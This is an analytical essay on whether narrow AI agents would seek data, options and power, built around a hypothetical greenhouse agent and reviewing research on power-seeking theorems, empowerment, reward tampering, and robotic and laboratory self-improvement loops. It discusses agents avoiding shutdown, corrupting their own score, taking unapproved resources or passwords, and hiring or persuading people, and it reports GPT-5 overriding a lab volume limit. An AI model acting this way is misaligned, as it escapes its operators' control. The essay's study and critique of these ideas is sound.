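Most of Gwern's argument is about which systems people will build and buy, and it gives developers a reason to let a model choose its training examples. By the break-even rule, a deployed model has the same reason only if better learning would raise its own score before its task ends. The levels also differ in how much access they need. The greenhouse agent can study a leaf for longer without new permission, but it cannot keep a row of plants dry without control of the valves. Gwern also writes that "You need the right data, not more data", so premise 2 is a weaker reason for unlimited collection than it first appears.

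### What current models do with the choice

Experiments with language models give this argument mixed support. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, used models to choose which experiments to run next, then replaced the true outcomes with randomly shuffled ones. The models did no worse, which suggests that their choices depended on prior knowledge and not on the results. Standard statistical methods consistently outperformed the models.

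More recent models do use the results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), models searched for genes that produce a given effect when switched off. Every model did worse when the researchers withheld which earlier choices had succeeded. A system trained specifically to adapt to feedback still did better than the general models.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how five frontier models made such choices on seven datasets, including protein engineering and catalyst design. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no configuration did so on average. They gave new data too much weight. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but mostly proposed candidates close to those they had already seen. When the researchers removed the history of earlier experiments from the prompt,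 the models explored again. An ideal agent would not need the history removed, because it could ignore it.

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) uses protein experiments to separate a model's choice of data from its other decisions. The model began with 96 measurements and got 96 more in each of six rounds, across 36 datasets. Its edits to the prediction program helped somewhat. Its choice of measurements was not detectably better than fixed rules that also adapt to results, and repeated feedback was not detectably better than a single recommendation at the start. The study could not establish that the methods were equal, so a modest advantage remains possible.

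Models can get better at preparing their own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite passages into study material for itself and rewarded it when the updated version answered questions better. Its accuracy without seeing the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. On a small set of visual puzzles, a model that chose its own training settings succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had practised choosing them. A setup designed by people still did better, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the small model could solve with suitable training. In both tests, the gain came from better use of material the model already had.

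Agents that train other models often have too much data. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), an agent threw out a set of noisy outside examples, and accuracy on a science test rose from 69.6% to 72.6%. On a programming test, adding solutions written by another model lowered the score from 96.9% to 94.5%, so the agent went back to using correct answers from the model it was training. The agents in *AutoTrainess* (2026) tended to study a model's remaining failures late in the process and add examples that targeted them. Adding data related to the test was among the actions most strongly associated with progress, but it coincided with an improvement in only 8 of 26 cases.

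*WeightLoop* (2026) describes the closest example to one cycle of a self-improvement loop. Its programs use each round of measurements to update the model that selects the next experiments. Four scientific predictors had errors 5.10% to 18.56% lower with these programs than with Adam, a standard training method, given the same feedback. The comparison therefore shows how much better the programs learned from the same feedback, but not how much additional feedback would have helped.

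Premise 2 therefore holds for these systems, but in a weaker form than Good's theorem suggests. Well-chosen data helps them, but they waste part of its value, and extra data can make them worse. In all these experiments, the researchers either supplied the data or allowed the systems to choose it, so the results are not evidence about whether an agent would take data without permission.

### Reading the incentive from a graph

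The blight calculation needs probabilities, which a company often doesn't have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that needs only a causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. One node is the agent's decision and at least one is its score. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

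In the greenhouse, humidity affects blight, blight affects both the leaves and the harvest, and spraying also affects the harvest. To find out whether the agent could gain by observing the leaves, draw an arrow from the leaves to the decision. Then check whether any path still connects the leaves to the score, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Two rules determine whether a path is blocked:

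- If influence runs through a variable, or spreads out from it in both directions, the path is blocked once the agent knows that variable.
- If two arrows meet at a variable, the path is blocked unless the agent knows that variable or something it affects.

Blight affects both the leaves and the harvest, which creates a path between them. The path is open at first, so photographs of the leaves can be valuable. Once the agent has a perfect blight test, the path is blocked, and the photographs and humidity readings lose their value for this decision.

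Under the second rule, a new sensor can also give an agent a reason to want data about the sensor itself. Suppose that an alarm sounds if blight appears or if a cable is faulty. An agent that hears the alarm has a reason to check the cable, because a faulty cable would explain the noise. Checking the cable would tell the agent nothing about blight if it hadn't heard the alarm.

Removing one of an agent's inputs can also give it a reason to seek others. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their high schools. In their example, race affects grades only through the school, so a system that already has the school gains nothing from data on race. If the university withholds the school, race becomes useful because it helps predict which school the applicant attended. Likewise, a company that blocks one of its agent's data sources may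 make a substitute more attractive to the agent.

If every path is blocked, the variable has no value, whatever the probabilities are. If a path is open, the variable would have value under some probabilities and losses, but may not under the actual ones. The 10-tonne and 50-tonne sprays have the same graph, yet the blight test is worth 6 tonnes with the 10-tonne spray and nothing with the 50-tonne spray. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs don't measure the strength of an incentive and don't handle changing causal relationships well. The second limit matters here because an agent that keeps adding sensors and tools changes its graph on every turn of the loop.

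### Raising the score without learning anything

The same graphs show when an agent could gain by changing a variable. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and it requires a path from the decision through the variable to the score. Their example is a recommender system that earns its score from clicks. The posts it chooses affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. Posts that provoke strong emotions might make the user's clicks easier to predict.

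Sometimes an agent changes something to learn more. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes the incentive to intervene for better information from the incentive to do so for a direct effect on the score. The greenhouse agent might turn on a lamp so that its camera can see the leaves. The light doesn't help the tomatoes grow, but the pictures help the agent make better spraying decisions.

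An agent scored on the accuracy of its forecasts could also make the world easier to forecast. If the company scored the greenhouse agent on its temperature predictions, the agent could make them very accurate by holding the heaters at one setting all year, even though the tomatoes might die. Gwern's essay mentions a similar worry from Bostrom, that even a system built only to answer questions might simplify or control the world to make the questions easier.

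Corrupting the measurement is different again, because it raises the agent's score without adding to its knowledge. Suppose the company scores the agent by the reading on the packing-room scale, and the agent can change the scale's calibration. If it makes the scale read 4% too high, 100 tonnes appears as 104, the same rise that the extra thermometers brought. In the graph, a path now runs from the decision to the reading without passing through the harvest. The agent may even lose knowledge, because a forecasting program that trains on the false readings will learn the wrong relation between heat and yield. If the scale always read 104, the agent could learn nothing about the harvest from it.

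Corrupting the score is dangerous in itself, and it can also take the place of the loop. An agent that can set its own score has little reason to buy cameras or study blight, although it may have a reason to keep people away from the scale. Whether the agent is tempted to corrupt its score depends on what its objective refers to. If it aims at the tomatoes themselves rather than the score, a false reading doesn't directly help it, and accurate readings are worth protecting.

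Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the recommender on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the score, while finding posts the user already likes still does. The greenhouse company could similarly use the weight that the buyer records at its own warehouse. As long as the agent could not access the buyer's records, the blight test would keep its full value and recalibrating the packing-room scale would be pointless.

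## Why an agent with one task would want more ways to act

The blight test adds 6 tonnes a season only if the agent can also spray, and spraying adds nothing without the test. So data and ways to act can be far more useful together than separately. Premise 3 is the general claim that more ways to act would raise the agent's expected score.

### The best of several options

A small model shows how much an extra option might add. Suppose that each option has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the agent sees all the values before it chooses. The best of n options is below x only if all n of them are, which has a probability of xⁿ. The average value of the best option is therefore:

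∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

One option is worth 0.5 on average, two are worth 0.67 and three are worth 0.75. The second option adds 0.17, the third adds 0.08, and the tenth adds less than 0.01. If each new option also takes away 0.01, the agent should stop at nine.

Returns also diminish for any other spread of values, as long as new options come from the same source as the old ones. A new option helps only if it beats the best one so far, and that gets harder as the best one improves. The greenhouse agent would gain little from a thirteenth irrigation valve. It might gain much more from a supply of carbon dioxide, which could raise the yield beyond what water and heat can achieve. The blight test and the spray are exceptions for a different reason, since neither adds anything until the agent has both.

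The model also assumes that the agent knows what each option is worth. An agent that chose at random would get 0.5 on average, however many options it had. An agent that relies on rough estimates will tend to pick options it has overrated, and the overestimate is likely to grow with the number of options it compares.

### Control that an agent can observe

In 2005, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a way to measure an agent's options without reference to any goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

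E = max Σ p(a) · p(s | a) · log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

Here a is a sequence of actions, s is the agent's sensor reading afterwards, p(s | a) is the probability of that reading after those actions, and p(s) is its overall probability. The sum runs over all action sequences and readings. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the agent might choose each sequence. The value is in bits. If each sequence has only one possible result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

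Suppose each of the greenhouse's twelve valves is either open or shut, and each open valve lets through the same amount of water. The agent can choose among 4,096 settings, but the water meter shows only how many valves are open, so there are 13 possible readings and the agent's empowerment is 3.7 bits. A flow sensor on every valve would raise this to 12 bits without any new valves.

Klyubin and his colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated world of square cells. Their agent could move one cell at a time or stay still, so after five steps it could be in any of 61 cells, which is 5.93 bits. A fixed box reduced this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could produce about 220 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could not perceive the box, pushing it added nothing.

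In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) then used the measure to design agents. They placed an agent near a source whose signal weakened with distance and used simulated evolution to choose its sensor. The sensor could have up to 20 detectors and reported only which of them received the strongest signal. Each design's score was the agent's empowerment over four steps, minus a small penalty for each detector. For agents that started up to 11 cells from the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that indicated the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they formed an arc that indicated only direction. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had fixed the sensor and evolved the agent's movements instead, and they found many different optimal sets of movements.

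They also had a controller push a cart with a pole hinged to its top, without telling it to keep the pole upright. The controller chose whichever push led to the state with the highest empowerment over the next ten steps. This was enough to balance the pole, since a fallen pole no longer responds to the cart.

In each case the researchers made empowerment the goal, whereas a narrow agent has a goal of its own. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe an animal that lives in complete darkness and has eyes that take resources to maintain. Selection for empowerment will remove the eyes. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, selection will preserve both, even if the flash is useless. The greenhouse agent has no reason to want such a flash, because a flash does not help tomatoes grow. Empowerment explains why an agent that gains a new way to act may then want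 a new sensor. But the agent needs the sensor less than empowerment implies, because a reliable carbon dioxide pump would raise the yield even if the agent could not observe its effect.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reintroduces goals by averaging over many of them. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. In that total, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

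They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent will earn if it acts optimally, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3. These are the averages for one and two options in the small model.

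The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. To count them, Turner and colleagues take one reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent will spend the rest of time in one of four states: switched off, growing tomatoes, growing cucumbers or growing peppers. It can reach any of them and cares only about its long-run average reward. The four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1. The switched-off state gets the 10 in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids being switched off.

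The general result compares two actions, A and B. If the futures A makes possible include a copy of those B makes possible, A is optimal for at least as many arrangements as B, as long as the agent can't reach either set of futures another way. Choosing A also tends to bring more power. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, a related theorem implies most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. One of the paper's examples keeps the rules of movement in the game Pac-Man but varies the scoring. Moving towards a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities, so most scoring systems favour staying alive.

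The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that fully observes its state and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks give an agent only partial information and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

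### From useful to sought

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these results fall well short of justifying the fears they are often used to support. Like the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he distinguishes the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that pursuing some power, as nearly everyone does in seeking a salary, is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, which hardly anyone tries to do.

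How much the bank example helps depends on what else the agent cares about. An agent that cared only about tonnes of tomatoes would have no sense of fairness to hold it back, and would refrain only if the attempt would lose it too many tonnes. The objection is stronger for a general language model that a company has told to raise yields. Its task is narrow, but its training may also have made it reluctant to deceive people or use other people's passwords.

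Thorstad reports that if we assume little about an agent's designers, Gallow's results support only the claims that agents tend to keep options open, preserve their present goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also doubts that keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower people, since a world with fewer independent people may offer fewer kinds of interaction.

Thorstad also questions whether it matters what "most" rearrangements of an agent's rewards would favour. An agent maximises the objective it has, however many rearrangements would favour something else. The count is relevant only if we don't know which objective an agent will end up with, but developers do not assign rewards at random. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the moral values of these acts would favour something other than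 helping, but this gives us no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That may be so, but the theorems do not show how hard it is. Thorstad also objects that people who use such models to predict catastrophe imagine agents clever enough to overcome humanity, yet represent the agents' thinking with a simple form of reward learning. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjectured that, for most settings of the reward, sufficiently capable agents trained by reward would tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this conjecture needs its own argument.

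His most revealing example concerns how the theorems count states. Suppose developers replace the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, but then we can infer little from the number of states about how the agent would regard shutdown. Or the defender could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to retire them.

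The same thing happens in the four-state example. If we divide "switched off" into nine states, according to which lights stay on in the greenhouse, there are twelve states in all. The highest reward now belongs to a switched-off state in three quarters of the arrangements. Nothing about the greenhouse has changed, so the original result depended on our description of it. The theorems are still correct, but anyone who applies them to a real agent must first show that the agent distinguishes between outcomes as the model does.

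### Options that nobody can rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea with fewer assumptions. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events and maximise the expected value of the final outcome. He defines an agent as gaining power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

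If an agent keeps everything it could already do and gains something new, its best expected result cannot fall. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the larger set of possibilities than the smaller one. He also shows that if the set grows in every direction, so that the agent can improve on its old prospects whatever it values, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the larger set, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to expanding the set in this way because they help with so many things.

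Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Suppose the greenhouse's season can end in four ways and the company offers the agent one of two powers. A veto would let the agent rule out any one ending, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost would let it raise the probability of any one ending to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

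| Agent's values | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three endings worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One ending worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto and one that is hard to please wants the boost, so we can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing how easy it is to please. Tarsney generalizes this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

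He makes an exception for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about nearly any outcome with little need to compromise, so it would tempt most agents unless they were already content or had to give up a great deal to try. Where there are many strong actors and pursuing power is risky, he thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. This suggests that the general argument is weakest at the start of the loop, when the greenhouse agent has only a few valves and a small budget.

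Tarsney's first results also raise a question about how to define power. He quotes Gallow's complaint that if power is the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, then it is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary but points out that they also predict that agents will sometimes give something up or take a risk for a wider set of possibilities. He notes that acquiring free information is a special case, so the same account covers Good's theorem, money and survival.

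### Planning to plan better

In their online essay *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo argue that every standard instrumental goal is a way to bring about more or better planning towards the agent's final goal. They use "planning" broadly, to include carrying out a plan and following rules of thumb that lead to similar behaviour.

An agent can follow this maxim by improving its own planning, for instance with new data or a faster algorithm. It can also gain better options, such as more resources, or keep more planners working toward its goal by staying in operation, recruiting helpers or building successors. On this view, Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists describe different parts of the same process, in which self-preservation keeps a planner working and resources widen what it can do.

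Kumar and Kokotajlo explain why this process is valuable. If no obvious action will achieve the goal now, an agent can leave the rest of the work to its later self, and should leave that self in a better position than its present one. Ordering leaf cameras lets the greenhouse agent make a better-informed decision about spraying next month, even though the order does nothing for the tomatoes today.

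They themselves raise the objection that, with "planner" and "better" defined so broadly, the claim may be true by definition, and they reply "Fair enough". They defend it only as a useful way to think about agency, and agree that more detailed lists of instrumental goals are still needed. One commenter objected that you could just as easily say that better planning serves the acquisition of resources. Another pointed out that an agent with a complete table of the best action for every situation could not improve its planning, yet would still stay alive and gather resources. A third replied that anything that behaves like a planner counts as one, so the table would count too. This answers the objection by broadening the claim further, which makes it harder to see what behaviour could count against it.

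An agent that only improved its planning would never grow a tomato. Kumar and Kokotajlo answer that an agent should act directly on its goal whenever an obvious action is available. A reply in the discussion goes much further, claiming that for almost any goal the best strategy is to focus on better planning and think about the goal itself only occasionally. That could be true of a very hard goal with no deadline, but it is false for an agent whose task ends before the gains from better planning exceed the effort spent on it.

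The essay also describes how an agent might come to seek money or knowledge without calculating their value. If these things help in many different environments, they probably help in the one where the agent is trained, and training could then make it pursue them for their own sake. The agent could keep pursuing them even in a task where they no longer helped. Whether training has this effect has to be tested in actual training runs, because it doesn't follow from the definition of planning.

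### When the objective is known

Most of these difficulties come from not knowing what the agent wants. We know what the greenhouse agent is for, so we can rank its options by expected tonnes without a general measure of power. The veto and the boost are easy to compare once the company states how much each outcome is worth.

An extra option that uses no resources still cannot lower the best expected score of an agent with a known objective, but it raises that score only if it allows a plan better than the agent's present best one. Control of the car park lights would increase the greenhouse agent's empowerment but add nothing to the harvest. A larger budget is more likely to help because it can pay for many things, including machines and people to do physical work. Researchers can use the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to identify some useless options without any numbers, since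 an agent cannot gain by controlling something that has no causal path to its score.

Extra options usually have drawbacks. The agent may have to spend part of its budget to get them, and comparing more plans takes time. People also respond to what an agent can do. A manager might let it control the heating because it has no access to the payment system, but withdraw that permission if it gains access. In that case, the extra option could lower the yield even if the agent never used it.

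A bounded objective limits the gain further. Suppose the company asks for 104 tonnes by October and counts anything less as failure, and the agent already has a 95% chance of success. No additional valve, budget or password can raise that chance by more than 5 percentage points. If trying to get one carries a 6% risk that the company will shut the agent down and miss the target, the attempt isn't worth it. An instruction to maximise the yield has no such limit, so each new kind of action could still increase it.

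The agent might not take an unapproved action even when doing so would clearly raise the score. Turner has since argued that predictions of harmful behaviour always depend on how an AI generates and selects its plans. Suppose that the best plan within the greenhouse agent's permissions yields 104 tonnes, and a plan that uses the second greenhouse's water supply yields 106. The pipes and the weather determine this 2-tonne difference, but whether the agent accepts the lower yield depends on how it chooses between plans. An agent that simply picks the plan with the highest yield will take the water, while one that rejects unapproved plans will not.

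Some people reply that the danger lies in the task, because most plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are harmful. Turner answers that this still assumes something about which plans an AI is likely to consider and choose. An agent that keeps looking until it finds a plan that passes its safety check might succeed less often, but it would not choose at random from all the plans that work. Two agents with the same objective and the same valves could therefore treat the neighbour's water differently, and predicting what either would do requires evidence about how it selects plans.

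## How software agents come to act on the physical world

To use the second greenhouse's water, an agent must get a valve there opened. This requires physical actuation, which means changing the material world through machines the agent controls or people who act for it. An operator may assign the agent a robot, or the agent may send commands to equipment on a network. It may also pay or persuade people to do the work.

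Premise 3 depends on how well these routes work, but the weak conclusion also depends on whether someone gave the agent access or it took the access itself. For example, a manager might deliberately connect a pump to the agent, or the agent might find the pump's password in a shared folder and use it. Running the pump takes the same skill in both cases, so we can't infer from a demonstration of that skill whether an agent would take control of a pump without permission.

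### Robots that an operator assigns

To use a robot, an agent needs a connection to it, readings from its sensors and a program that turns decisions into movements. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much the company's language model, Claude, helps people with this. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly divided into two teams and given a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both completed.

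The team with Claude had its biggest advantage in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method after reading false claims about it online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

In August 2025, when the first experiment took place, the best Claude model could not connect to the robot without help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team in *Project Fetch: Phase two*. In under ten minutes, the model finished the four tasks that both teams had completed in the first experiment. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it couldn't control the pushes precisely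 enough.

In this second experiment, a researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but those steps gave the model all of its access to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the faster results to general progress in language models, since Anthropic had made no special effort to teach Claude robotics. A company that buys a general model to check invoices may therefore get one that can also operate a robot, if somebody connects the two.

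### How robots learn from their own attempts

A robot that improves with practice is more useful to an agent. Usually, the robot attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, developers retrain the model that controls the robot on the results, and the cycle repeats. Each action also produces data, so an agent that gains a new way to act also gains a new source of data.

Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) describes an early self-improvement loop for robots. People first guided a robotic arm through a new task hundreds of times. A specialised copy of the RoboCat model learned from these demonstrations and practised the task. The developers then added recordings of the demonstrations and the practice to the training data for the next general version. Given the same number of demonstrations, the last version learned unfamiliar tasks about twice as well as the first. But it had also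 trained on more varied data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice.

*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SILVR (earlier SAIL) that plans by generating a short video of the task being done. A second model predicts the movements that would lead from each frame to the next. After each round of attempts, the system trains on the successful ones. In simulation, its success rate rose quickly but levelled off at about the fifth round. Luo and colleagues suspect that the system had settled on one strategy for each task and kept collecting similar experience.

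SILVR was also tested on a real robot arm. In each round, the arm made 30 attempts at pushing cups or 36 at opening drawers, and a person judged each attempt. The arm improved steadily only when a large model trained on internet video helped generate the plans. Without that help, its performance stayed flat or fell.

A simple verdict of success or failure says little about which movements mattered in a task that lasts several minutes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, address this with a method called RECAP. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and their robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. RECAP trains a second model to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. It then calculates an "advantage" for each action:

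A = (sum of rewards over the next N steps) + V(later) − V(now)

Each step has a reward of −1, and V is minus the estimated number of steps remaining. If the estimate is 100 steps and falls to 80 after the robot moves for 10 steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot has saved 10 steps. If the robot instead drops a cup during those 10 steps and the estimate rises to 140, the advantage is −10 − 140 + 100 = −50.

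RECAP labels each recorded action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold, and retrains the robot's model on all of them. When the robot is then used, the model receives its instruction with the label "positive" attached. This lets the model learn from failures without imitating them. Human corrections are always labeled positive, on the assumption that experts correct the robot well.

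Other groups have since built on the company's models. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots that share their experience to improve one common model, which started from π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. People first taught the robots five tasks through demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 36.3%. Training on people's corrections of the robots' mistakes as they worked raised the average to 81.0%. After that the robots learned only from their own actions, and the average reached 97.3%.

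When a robot fails, their system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments. It then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. If one robot fumbles a charger, it can learn from another that placed the charger correctly from nearly the same position.

| System and task | Practice | Result | Human help |
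|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCat, unfamiliar tasks | About 10,000 attempts per training task | Success rose from 36% to 74% | 100 to 1,000 demonstrations per training task |
| SILVR, 12 simulated tasks | 30 attempts a round, four rounds | Success rose from 14.7% to 44.2% | None during the rounds, as the simulator judged success |
| π∗0.6, folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts a round, two rounds | Success passed 90%, and the robots finished 50% more items per hour | Judging attempts and resetting the scene |
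| π∗0.6, assembling boxes | 960 attempts a round, two rounds | About 90% success at folding and labelling, with twice as many boxes per hour | Judging, resetting, and an expert ready to correct 360 attempts a round |
| Robot fleet, packing phones | Shared practice by 96 robots | Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% | Judging and resetting |

The fleet's results are the strongest here because the researchers tested each model in 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. The trained models also beat six people operating the robots by remote control, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. But packing a phone by remote control is awkward, so this does not mean that the robots were better than people using their own hands.

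The researchers also tried their own version of RECAP on phone packing. It reached 75.0%, slightly below the model it started from, but they ran only one round. Physical Intelligence had seen something similar with boxes, where the number finished per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

Between RoboCat and the fleet, people's work shifted from showing robots what to do towards judging their attempts and resetting the scene afterwards. Software can do some of the judging. When Luo and colleagues replaced the simulator's assessments with those of a model that interprets images, SILVR still improved, from 17.0% to 38.4%. Resetting the scene is harder to automate, because a person or machine has to unpack the phone before a robot can pack it again.

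These cycles made robots better at tasks that their developers had chosen, but didn't give them new kinds of access. A robot that packs phones more reliably has the same arms and cameras as before. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence started every round from the same pre-trained model, rather than the previous round's model, because this helped to prevent its behaviour from drifting over several rounds. The store of recorded attempts grew with each round, so improvements carried over mainly through data.

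### Networked machines and automated laboratories

Networked equipment is easier for software to use than a walking robot. An agent needs an account, a machine that accepts commands and some knowledge of what the machine does. The greenhouse agent had all three on its first day, but the valves and heaters it controlled could only water and heat the greenhouse. An automated laboratory, by contrast, can mix thousands of different liquids and measure the results.

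In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's narrow task was to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein with an extract of bacterial cells instead of living bacteria. GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 recipes in four copies. Machines mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours), and measured how much protein each recipe had made. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

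Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best recipe another group had published, and produced 27% more protein per litre. However, Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the other group's report rather than measuring it themselves. Staff also prepared the tubes for the final comparison by hand, because tubes give higher yields than the small wells on the plates. When they tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, it made enough of only six to detect with a standard test.

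The project is also a real example of the approved kind of loop in the greenhouse. At first GPT-5 could choose only from a fixed list of ingredients, but it often suggested others in its laboratory notebook. The researchers asked it to rank these suggestions, bought the ones that were available and added them for later rounds. Before the fourth round they also gave it a computer, web access, more detailed measurements and the other group's paper, and costs then fell and yields rose sharply.

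In explaining the jump, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises the model's wider access, especially to a computer and the web. But the laboratory had also just switched to a different DNA template and improved its cell extract, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The order of events is clearer. GPT-5 asked for more ingredients because they might help with its task, and people decided which ones it got.

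Ginkgo employees also kept control of the machines by writing all the instructions that ran them. GPT-5 only filled in a digital form listing the ingredients and amounts for each well, and software checked each form before the laboratory ran it. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had basic design errors. In one of them, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a standard solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. The error was harmless, but the software had no rule against the change, so the limit the staff intended did not restrict GPT-5 until the researchers added it to the check.

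The laboratory also depended on people to prepare ingredients, load plates and fix problems such as solutions that formed solid particles. OpenAI acknowledges that these tasks still needed human oversight. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories. An operator can therefore slow the loop by cutting its budget, even if the model designs experiments for almost nothing.

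### People the agent pays

An agent without a robot can still act on the physical world by hiring people. It needs money it is allowed to spend, a way to contact workers, clear instructions and some way to check the result. A company that lets an agent buy parts may not realise that it has also let the agent hire people. For example, the greenhouse agent could order a valve with installation included, and a plumber would come to fit it.

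For an agent with a short task, hiring a person will often be the cheapest way to act on the physical world. If a robot that can fit valves costs €20,000 and a plumber charges €200 a visit, the robot is cheaper only after 100 visits. An agent that needs only three valves fitted has no reason to buy it. A plumber can also deal with a rusted pipe or a locked cupboard, which a robot trained on clean, accessible pipes might not manage.

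In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran before its robot experiments, Claude managed a small shop in the company's office, and people did the physical work. Ginkgo staff played a similar role when they bought ingredients at GPT-5's suggestion. In both cases, a company set up the arrangement and decided that its people would help. The experiments show that a model can direct physical work through people, but not that it could recruit strangers for a purpose its operator had not approved.

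Workers are also less predictable than a pump. A plumber may turn down the job, ask what the valve is for, or phone the manager. This gives the company a chance to notice something odd, if the plumber knows whom to phone. If the order looks like the greenhouse's other orders, the plumber has little reason to check whether a person wrote it.

### People the agent persuades

An agent that cannot pay people to act for it may still be able to persuade them, and for that it needs only a way to send messages and a person who can do what it wants. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive current models are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). After finding that AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did, they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These canvassers had typically had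 about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

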